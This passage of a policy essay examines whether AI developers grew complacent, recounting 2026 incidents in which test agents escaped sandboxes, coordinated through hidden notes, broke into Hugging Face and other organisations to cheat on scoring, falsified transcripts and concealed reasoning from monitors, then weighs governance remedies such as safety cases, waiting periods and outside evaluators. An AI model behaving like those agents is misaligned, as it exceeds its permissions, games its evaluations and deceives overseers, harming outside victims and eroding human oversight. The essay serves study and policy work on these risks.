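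A complacent company would keep reducing scrutiny as clean launches accumulated, whatever its competitors did, and a new test result would rarely reverse the decline. The record partly fits this pattern, since testing shrank from GPT-4 to o3 while the models grew stronger and nothing terrible happened. But METR's time with OpenAI's models then rose from one week to four, and both OpenAI and Anthropic added protections because they could not rule out a danger, without waiting for an accident. A generally complacent company would not do that, though a company that does could still be complacent about dangers its framework doesn't name, as NASA was about foam while it watched the O-rings.

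The competition theory predicts that companies will loosen their rules when a rival is close, give the rival as the reason, and be willing to slow down together. That matches the rule changes almost exactly. OpenAI's clause is about what competitors do, and Kaplan gave competitors as the reason for Anthropic's change. The theory also matches some of the timing. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "Code Red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, as Qi recounts, and GPT-5.2 came out that month, 29 days after its predecessor. The theory is also consistent with Mythos, because a company that believes it is ahead has less to lose by waiting, particularly if waiting brings in paying partners.

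Competition is therefore the best-supported explanation for the weaker promises and the fast launches. However, the evidence is biased toward it, because executives can say publicly that competitors forced a decision but don't announce that their company has stopped worrying. Public statements would point to competition even if complacency were half the cause.

The effects of a safe record and of competition can't be separated by date either. Between 2023 and 2026 the developers' records without catastrophe grew longer while their competitors drew closer, so a trend in testing that follows one will follow the other. The two probably also reinforce each other. A manager who has to cut four weeks from a schedule will look first at the tests that have never stopped a launch, and a long run of harmless models makes those tests seem the safest to drop. If an earlier model had caused a disaster,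 competitors would have been just as close, but the manager would have had a much harder time cutting the tests.

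## What did developers do when warnings came in 2026?

A company's response to bad news is a better sign of whether it is complacent than the time it spends on testing. A complacent company tends to dismiss early signs of trouble because previous ones came to nothing, but a company that was right to relax should still take them seriously. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability.

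### The break-ins

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes to keep them off the internet. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents in contact with one another took part, although they recognised that it was out of bounds.

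The agents were trying to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any of the company's models. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They had misunderstood the scoring, so none of this raised their marks.

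Hugging Face noticed first and announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. The agents had meanwhile broken into OpenAI's internal systems too, and an alert there on 19 July led the company to connect the two break-ins a day later.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations across six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. The test environment, run by an outside company called Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, although Anthropic had told the models that it wasn't. In the worst case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

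On 5 August Meta disclosed a break-in and also blamed it on a configuration mistake in a test by Irregular, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 September, after inquiries from the Wall Street Journal, Google reported that its Gemini model had got into three companies in May.

| Developer | Earliest known activity | When the company recognised it | Public disclosure |
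|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May, during training; Hugging Face break-in, 11–13 July | One team in late May; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
| Google | May | Unknown | 18 September |

For about three months, Anthropic's safety record looked cleaner than it was. When the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a Claude model had already broken into a real organisation and nobody at Anthropic knew. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

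Anthropic generally checked only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. A random sample of one run in ten would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of one in a hundred would have had a 6% chance. This kind of checking can easily miss rare failures, and a company that finds none may think its models are behaving as intended.

### The signs OpenAI saw first

OpenAI had evidence of the problem two months before the attack. In May, agents in training that couldn't finish a task started trying to get around their restrictions and leaving notes for one another on an internal service. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team saw one agent using the notes and others going online without permission.

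On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to agents in a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service, and responders found the next day that agents had taken control of it. The responders shut the service down, closed the weaknesses they knew about and told the software's maker. The tests restarted on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

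Within two days, the responders in July had repaired the fault they had found. But they treated it only as a software flaw, when it was also evidence that the models would look for others. OpenAI says the leaders handling the response didn't know about the agents' message board or didn't understand its significance. If so, they were uninformed rather than complacent, because the message from the team that had seen the behaviour in May had not reached them.

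The decision on 27 June is harder to explain this way, since the staff on call had already connected the alarm to the message board. They may have thought that earlier odd behaviour had done no harm, which would be complacency, or they may have expected a hacking test to set off hacking alarms, which would be an understandable mistake. OpenAI gives no reason for the staff's advice. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a shorter post published the same day it wrote "should have".

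The delay also affected the model. The research model behind most of the attack was still in training while agents were swapping notes and reaching the internet. OpenAI later found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased over a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. Unlike an O-ring that survives a flight with some erosion, a model can learn from a near miss. If it gets away with cheating in training, it can become more inclined to cheat, so a company that ignores a near miss may make the next one more likely.

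### Were the safeguards set for weaker models?

OpenAI comes close to acknowledging this. In its technical report, it says it based the sandbox controls on its "understanding of the threat at the time", and concludes that some of them needed strengthening given what the models could do. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped by finding flaws that nobody knew about. The same sandbox would probably have held a model that couldn't find such flaws. OpenAI doesn't say which models it had in mind when it designed the controls, so the claim that it built them for weaker models is an inference.

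OpenAI also had safeguards that it didn't use in these tests, such as monitoring models' reasoning, which it already did in many of its main training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had since improved the system knowing what had happened.

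OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is reassuring for customers, but it also means that OpenAI's products earned their good record under protections that the tests removed. The record was therefore poor evidence about how the same models would behave in the tests, which were plainly more dangerous than ordinary use.

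Wijk and colleagues can't settle whether the safeguards had fallen behind, because they and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would not cover how well the safeguards worked. The three investigators spent six days at the company and took no payment. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch Sol lying but couldn't rule it out. They also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications were small, obvious experiments, but a company that judges its models by their logs now has to consider whether the models have altered those logs.

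Anthropic has been more explicit. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, when it needed several. Its July post had said that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and that the company had to change this way of thinking as AI became more capable.

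Anthropic began testing models' hacking ability in February 2025 with 40 practice challenges. At that time, a model that came across an open internet connection could probably have done little with it. By 2026, a model in the same position could break into a company. Somebody could have left a connection open in either year, but having no second safeguard was reasonable only while the models were weak.

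In early April the company had concluded that its risks were growing faster than its defences, partly because its methods of controlling and monitoring access hadn't been designed for so many autonomous agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. But in this effort the company overlooked the tests, especially those that outside companies ran.

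There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's test safeguards were suited to weaker models, and somewhat less evidence that OpenAI's were. Neither company has written that it kept its safeguards because earlier tests had gone well. Keeping them for that reason would be complacency, but busy staff who never thought about whether to change them would have kept them too.

### OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra

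OpenAI acted quickly once it knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By 23 July it had shut down work involving the research model and closely related models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

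OpenAI also now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the June alert counted as one of the most severe, the staff on call would have had to show that the alarm was false to let the test continue. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Brundage wanted, but it covers only incidents during development and testing.

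OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, only 45 days after linking its agents to Hugging Face. On 19 July, another unreleased model from Astra's family had used material left behind by earlier agents to regain control of one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI stresses that this was a distinct model whose later training differed from Astra's.

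OpenAI assumed that Astra was dangerous and relied on safeguards. It gave the model's full hacking ability only to a small group of testers and made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. OpenAI did not cite the safety of earlier models as proof that Astra was safe, so the release was not complacent in the most obvious sense.

But many of the safeguards inside the company were only weeks old. A quiet August was poor evidence that they worked, since OpenAI had paused much of the activity that had caused the trouble. AISI found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside a test's scope when its filters were off. This finding became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. Filters protect the public from such a model better than they protect a company whose staff need to run it without them.

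OpenAI soon had to stop again after an agent in a training run got round a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

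On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and the halt is the best example of the company correcting course before exposing the public to a model.

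OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure by then. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On the day OpenAI withheld the model, the research lab Transluce described attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them to the company.

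OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It doesn't appear to have announced an end to the pause, but part of it has probably ended, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into AISI's simulated network, which it could not have done without tools. It is unclear whether everything OpenAI paused has resumed.

### Fears inside the companies

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

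The article can't show how common these fears are, because two dozen people are a small part of two large companies, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But NASA's engineers were also far more worried about the shuttle than its managers were, and the engineers' view of the risk proved more accurate.

Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the systems monitoring them. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to disguise their actions but showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, where they discussed their plans openly. That is largely why investigators could work out what had happened. If newer models conceal their reasoning, the next incident may be harder to notice and understand. One of the investigators,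 writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In their replies, both companies accepted that there is a problem, but neither addressed the employees' claim that the strongest models can't be made safe enough to release.

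### Anthropic's halt in November

Six days later, Amodei published the essay announcing that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until January. Scripps News reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that customers keep the models they already have. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work from teams that make its models more capable.

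*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the essay in which Amodei said that Anthropic would require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models "than we had at that time". Anthropic decided that the precautions it had used for its last few models were no longer enough, where a complacent company would have cited those models as a reason to go ahead.

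In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so no rule required it to stop, and it is free to start again. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its safety progress by January was unsatisfactory, WPXI reported, but Anthropic will judge that progress itself.

The cost of the delay is also hard to judge. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but he made the announcement 11 days after Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, and its share price rose 15.9% that day. The rise suggests that investors weren't alarmed by the delay, but share prices move for many reasons, so it doesn't show that the delay cost nothing.

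Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's essay. The pace alone doesn't show that Google was careless, since some of the models may have been small variations on others. But any competitor that held back during those weeks could expect to lose customers to Google. Anthropic had also released several updates to its Mythos and Fable models that autumn before its halt.

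### Did they correct course, or give way to pressure?

OpenAI's behaviour before 20 July suggests that developers act decisively only after they have harmed somebody. The company saw agents on the internet in May and lost control of an internal service in July, but it kept running the tests. It then learned that there was a victim, which had already gone public. Anthropic searched for break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement, and Google disclosed its own break-ins only after a newspaper asked.

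Developers disclosed even the August pauses in stages. Anthropic revealed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks only after most of the work had resumed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI.

However, Anthropic had also responded to warnings earlier in the year, when no outsider was known to have been harmed. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. It also withheld Mythos Preview from the public that month, before anyone had used the model in an attack.

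Anthropic described the February and April corrections to its training only on 31 August, when it had good reason to want to look careful. But in the same post it admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A company trying only to impress people would probably have left that out.

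Anthropic also revised its explanation of the break-ins. On 30 July it wrote that they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It found it somewhat reassuring that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised its target was real, but warned that three cases proved little. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidentally open connection could not explain its actions. By the end of August, Anthropic was also attributing the break-ins to the models' recklessness and their tendency to reason their way to a convenient conclusion.

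OpenAI and Anthropic both noticed warnings before July, but they usually responded by repairing the particular fault. OpenAI stopped whole lines of work only after an attack on an outside organisation. Anthropic had gone further in April, but it looked for danger in its products, training and internal systems, and overlooked the tests it had asked others to run.

After July, both companies were willing to stop in response to weaker warnings. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in internal tests, and Anthropic delayed a model it hadn't begun to train. They may have learned from the summer, or they may have known that regulators, investors and journalists would punish another failure. Either explanation fits the autumn decisions, but a company that acts only under pressure will become less cautious when the attention fades.

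Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test than its announcement in November. If the company's security and alignment still fall short of its own standard, another delay will give competitors more time to get ahead, and fewer people may be paying attention.

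## Which rules would stop a past record from deciding the next release?

Suppose Tarn's chief executive believes, after four safe models, that the fifth needs no special care. A rule that requires her to delay the launch if she thinks the model is dangerous will have no effect, because she doesn't think it is. To restrain her, a rule has to depend on something other than her confidence, such as a test result, a date or another person's consent.

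Seven remedies try to do this. The table shows how far each had got by early December 2026.

| Remedy | Law in the US and EU | Voluntary practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds set in advance | California: large developers must publish a framework and follow it | Twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025 | A government agency would set the thresholds |
| A new safety case for each model | California: large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment | OpenAI introduced safety cases in autumn 2026 | Compulsory risk assessments before training and internal use |
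| Access that widens with evidence | None | OpenAI and Anthropic have given some models to selected users first | Fixed schedules, so far worked out for driverless cars |
| A wait before a model helps build others | None | Anthropic is trying out 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| Outside evaluators and a power to block releases | EU: the Commission can seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted evaluators | Compulsory testing, and a US regulator able to block a release |
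| Shared limits on how well models predict text | None | OpenAI has published its own scores | Limits that all developers would observe |
| Near-miss reporting and withdrawal | California: developers must report certain critical incidents | Companies have disclosed some break-ins | Compulsory public reports of serious incidents |

### Thresholds written before the model exists

A company that sets a threshold commits itself before it knows which product the threshold will delay. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High capability in cybersecurity needs strong safeguards before release, however well its predecessors behaved. Such a rule restrains an overconfident company if the company sticks to its written test and the test measures the right danger.

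Some dangers have no threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI put long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests and undermining safeguards in a separate group of "research categories", which did not yet meet the criteria. So when its agents attacked Hugging Face, the framework had a threshold for how well a model could hack, but none for how readily it would get round its restrictions.

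The people who set a threshold can also move it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done with parts of their policies. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends frequent revision. He compares these policies to an early version of a product, which a company tests and improves. The policies are often vague and poorly justified, but rigorous ones could take decades to develop. He would rather critics asked how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve open questions.

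If Karnofsky is right, a company that never changed its thresholds would be stuck with bad ones. But an overconfident company will find reasons to revise them, and each change may look sensible compared with the last, as NASA's changes to its limit for turbine blades did. One compromise would be to let a looser rule apply only to models the company has not begun to train. Tarn could still correct a badly designed test, but it could not use the corrected version to approve a finished model.

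California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but a developer can amend its framework if it publishes its reasons. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the California law alongside its own policy. OpenAI did much the same, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. A company can probably drop a promise that appears only in its own policy without breaking the law.

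### A safety case for each model

A threshold requires someone to show that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, whereas a safety case requires the developer to give a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it for decisions about both developing and deploying a model.

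Suppose Tarn's case for its fourth model rested on that model's failure to break into the practice network, but the fifth model could break in. Staff who updated the old document for the fifth model might leave the original claim in. If they had to write the new case from scratch, they would discover the change when they looked for evidence. A rule could therefore require staff to support every claim with evidence from the new model or explain why older evidence still applies.

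On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for writing safety cases before reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for checks on whether a model recognises tests, with set levels at which training must stop. They also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and using a live monitor that can automatically pause training. They don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each level of capability brings new complexity, which makes them harder to write than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

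*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, says the guidelines ask for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. All three work for OpenAI and could share the same misplaced confidence, so thezvi would add board members and technical staff. The guidelines also ask for written dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the project has failed and explain why. These may do more to prevent complacency than another approval would, since somebody has to think through a failure that everyone else considers unlikely.

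By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases of its own. It wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions to move a model to the next stage, so some models could advance without that review. No law requires developers to make a strong case, before training an AI system, that it will remain under human control. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that nobody should train a system without such a case, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

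A confident team can write a long, persuasive safety case that leaves out a failure nobody imagined, so someone outside the team has to be able to reject the safety case.

### Access that widens with the evidence

Even a good safety case will miss something, so a company can limit the damage by starting with few users. Engineers who assess driverless cars have a formal method for this, called confidence bootstrapping. Salako and Muhammad describe how Bishop and colleagues calculate a cautious lower bound on the chance that a car will operate without failure over a limited future period. The operator keeps use small while this bound is low, and expands use as safe operation raises the bound.

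The following schedule for an AI model uses the same idea with invented numbers. Suppose Tarn is 90% confident that its fifth model will never cause a serious incident in ordinary use. If Tarn is wrong, incidents happen at some constant rate per user, which nobody knows. Let x be the chance that a faulty model would have got this far without an incident, and let r be the amount of use in the next stage divided by all the use so far. The chance of a serious incident in the next stage is then

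0.1(x − x^(1+r)) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

Tarn doesn't know x, so it uses whichever value gives the highest risk. If the next stage has as much use as all the earlier stages together, the worst-case risk is 2.6%. With three times as much it is 4.9%, and with nine times as much it is 7.1%. So if Tarn accepts at most a 5% risk in each stage after the first, it can always allow about three times as much use as it has already seen.

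| Month | Users | Total user-months at the end | Worst-case risk of a serious incident that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 12,000 | 16,000 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 48,000 | 64,000 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 192,000 | 256,000 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 768,000 | 1,024,000 | 4.9% |

(The monthly risks don't add up, because each assumes a different rate of incidents. The total can't exceed 10%.)

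In the first month Tarn has no evidence from users, so it can only limit how many people are exposed. If it then went straight from 1,000 users to 768,000, the worst-case risk would be 9.9%, almost as high as if it had skipped the first month.

A safe record from older models could still undermine this schedule by raising the starting figure of 90%. If four clean launches raised Tarn's confidence to 99%, the worst-case risk could never exceed 1%, and the rule would let Tarn release the model to everyone on the first day. If Tarn were only 80% confident, each stage could involve at most about 85% as much use as all earlier stages combined. Someone other than Tarn should therefore choose the starting figure, or a regulator could fix the rate of growth in use for every model.

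The schedule depends on incidents coming to light within the month, later users resembling earlier ones, and the model behaving the same way throughout. It would not help against a model that held off misbehaving until it had more users, or one whose first serious incident was a catastrophe. It also covers only outside users. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to vetted partners before the public because the government had asked it to, whereas a fixed schedule would apply to every model, whether or not anyone was worried.

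### Waiting periods

A waiting period is the hardest of the seven rules for a confident executive to argue with, because its length doesn't depend on what she believes. Anthropic is trying one for models that advance the state of the art. For 14 days after training ends, its staff may not use such a model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They may use it for safety and security research once the company has found it safe to use internally.

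Amodei wants a law that extends the wait to 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors. A government agency could lengthen it further. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that he compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor's reaction. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its own successor without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each model before it shapes the next.

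The extra weeks could make a large difference. If a model has a fault that shows up in safety research once every 30 days on average, researchers have a 37% chance of seeing it within 14 days, an 86% chance within 60 and a 95% chance within 90. But the wait only helps if researchers look for the fault and somebody acts on what they find, and it would end on schedule even if Tarn's staff spent it on other work.

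The wait also covers only one use of the model. Anthropic could sell a model to customers on the third day or the fifteenth without breaking the rule. That may fit the argument in *Beware delaying public deployment* that companies should release a model publicly before using it for AI research, but it means the wait does not address misuse by customers.

A company could evade the longer wait by making many improvements, each too small to count as "much more capable", or by describing ordinary research as safety work. It could also drop the shorter one. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

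### Outside evaluators and the power to block a release

Everyone who could enforce the rules so far works for the company that wants to launch. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei accepted that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, and he set out five principles for a federal law covering frontier developers:

1. Companies would assess risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally, as well as before release, and would publicly report serious incidents.
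2. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test models and audit companies. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply before a much more capable model could help improve its successors.
5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that crossed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

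An agency would set the levels in the fifth principle, and Diario TI notes that Amodei proposed no figures. He considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable, but preferred thresholds.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such a law should apply to companies rather than models. A law that covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computation may soon be out of date, and a model's abilities also depend on the software around it. The paper would have the law cover the large businesses that build the strongest systems. American law takes a similar approach in finance and insurance. Covering companies would also make it easier to regulate a model that its developer has not yet released.

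None of the five principles was federal law by early December. No US law required a company to get approval before releasing a model, and Senate Bill 53 doesn't give California the power to block a release. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses. Developers still don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model.

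Governments can sometimes stop a model by other means. The US government got Claude Fable 5 switched off in June by barring foreign nationals from it. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards, according to thezvi. But an export order or a lawsuit comes after somebody has become alarmed, whereas under Amodei's second principle a regulator would examine a model even if nobody at the company was worried about it.

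Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. thezvi called these excellent commitments but argues that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Even so, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The next day, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI announced that it had ended its September pause on 1 October and resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models. OpenAI may have restarted before anyone had found the vulnerabilities, which is a good reason to have outsiders check first.

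Evaluators can become complacent too. After a regulator has approved twenty harmless models, its staff may start to treat the twenty-first as a formality. thezvi doubts that required risk reports, tests or audits will have "teeth" unless the law specifies who can reject them and on what grounds. A regulator could check its own staff by secretly giving them a model with a known flaw. It could also assign a separate team to argue against each approval, much as NASA's software checkers acted as a hostile customer.

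Critics are also suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. In 2025 David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry leader shapes the rules to hold back its competitors. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) warns that the industry could write a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. It cites Washington state's facial recognition law, which Microsoft supported. That law made audits optional, when many campaigners had wanted to ban police from using the technology.

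Amodei answers part of this criticism by proposing that federal law set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. But UA.News reports that in October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture, arguing that capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the public is openly debating AI and distrusts the industry. Critics can reasonably judge the law by its text, regardless of who proposed it.

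### Limits based on perplexity

Regulators would still have to decide which models need the strictest checks, and tests of particular abilities often reveal a jump in ability only after it has happened. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more basic measure for this decision, called perplexity.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then, by the definition in *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index* (2013),

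perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

Pachocki reports the logarithm of this number. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. With a model at about 0.76, it began to get solutions to open mathematical problems it had been giving its models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the 0.76 model.

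Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between scores of 0.70 and 0.68. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI doesn't know what these abilities will be and may not be testing for them. Pachocki therefore wants all developers to agree not to pass a set score until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow.

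An agreed limit on perplexity deals directly with a danger that begins at an unknown level of capability. The company would have to stop at the agreed score even if every earlier model had been harmless and every current test looked reassuring. The company would also see the limit approaching, since perplexity falls gradually.

But the measure has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself. Developers use different data, so their scores aren't comparable, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. OpenAI tests on its own private code,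 so outsiders can't check its figures. An independent body could keep a secret set of texts and run every company's models on it, but no such test exists for this purpose.

Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. It is also unclear who would decide that monitoring had improved enough to go further. If each developer decided for itself, the most confident one would pass the limit first.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader version of the idea on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his essay. They would limit how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, and society could raise the limits as safety methods improved. At each level, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further, beginning with people's ability to monitor what the model was doing. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, they argue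 that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. Their statement doesn't cover how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Amodei's proposals are weaker on measurement but much clearer about who could stop a company from going ahead.

### Reporting near misses and withdrawing models

Some faults will get past all of these checks, so it matters whether the company learns of them and can act. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) imagine a company that raises customers' hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that an opposition group has used them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

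The company in this story can respond quickly because it prepared while nothing was wrong. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to choose in advance which events will trigger a response, who will decide, and how customers will manage without the model. As long as the weights are not public, a developer can then block certain users, limit how often they use the model, remove a feature, forbid a type of use or shut the model down. A company that can only shut the model down might hesitate, since a shutdown hurts every customer.

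A trigger written in advance guards against overconfidence only if people report the events that should set it off. Singh reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though it did so after the Hugging Face attack. thezvi would count an incident as soon as a model tries to do something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Otherwise, a company with good safeguards could record no incidents while its models tried harder every month to get past those safeguards.

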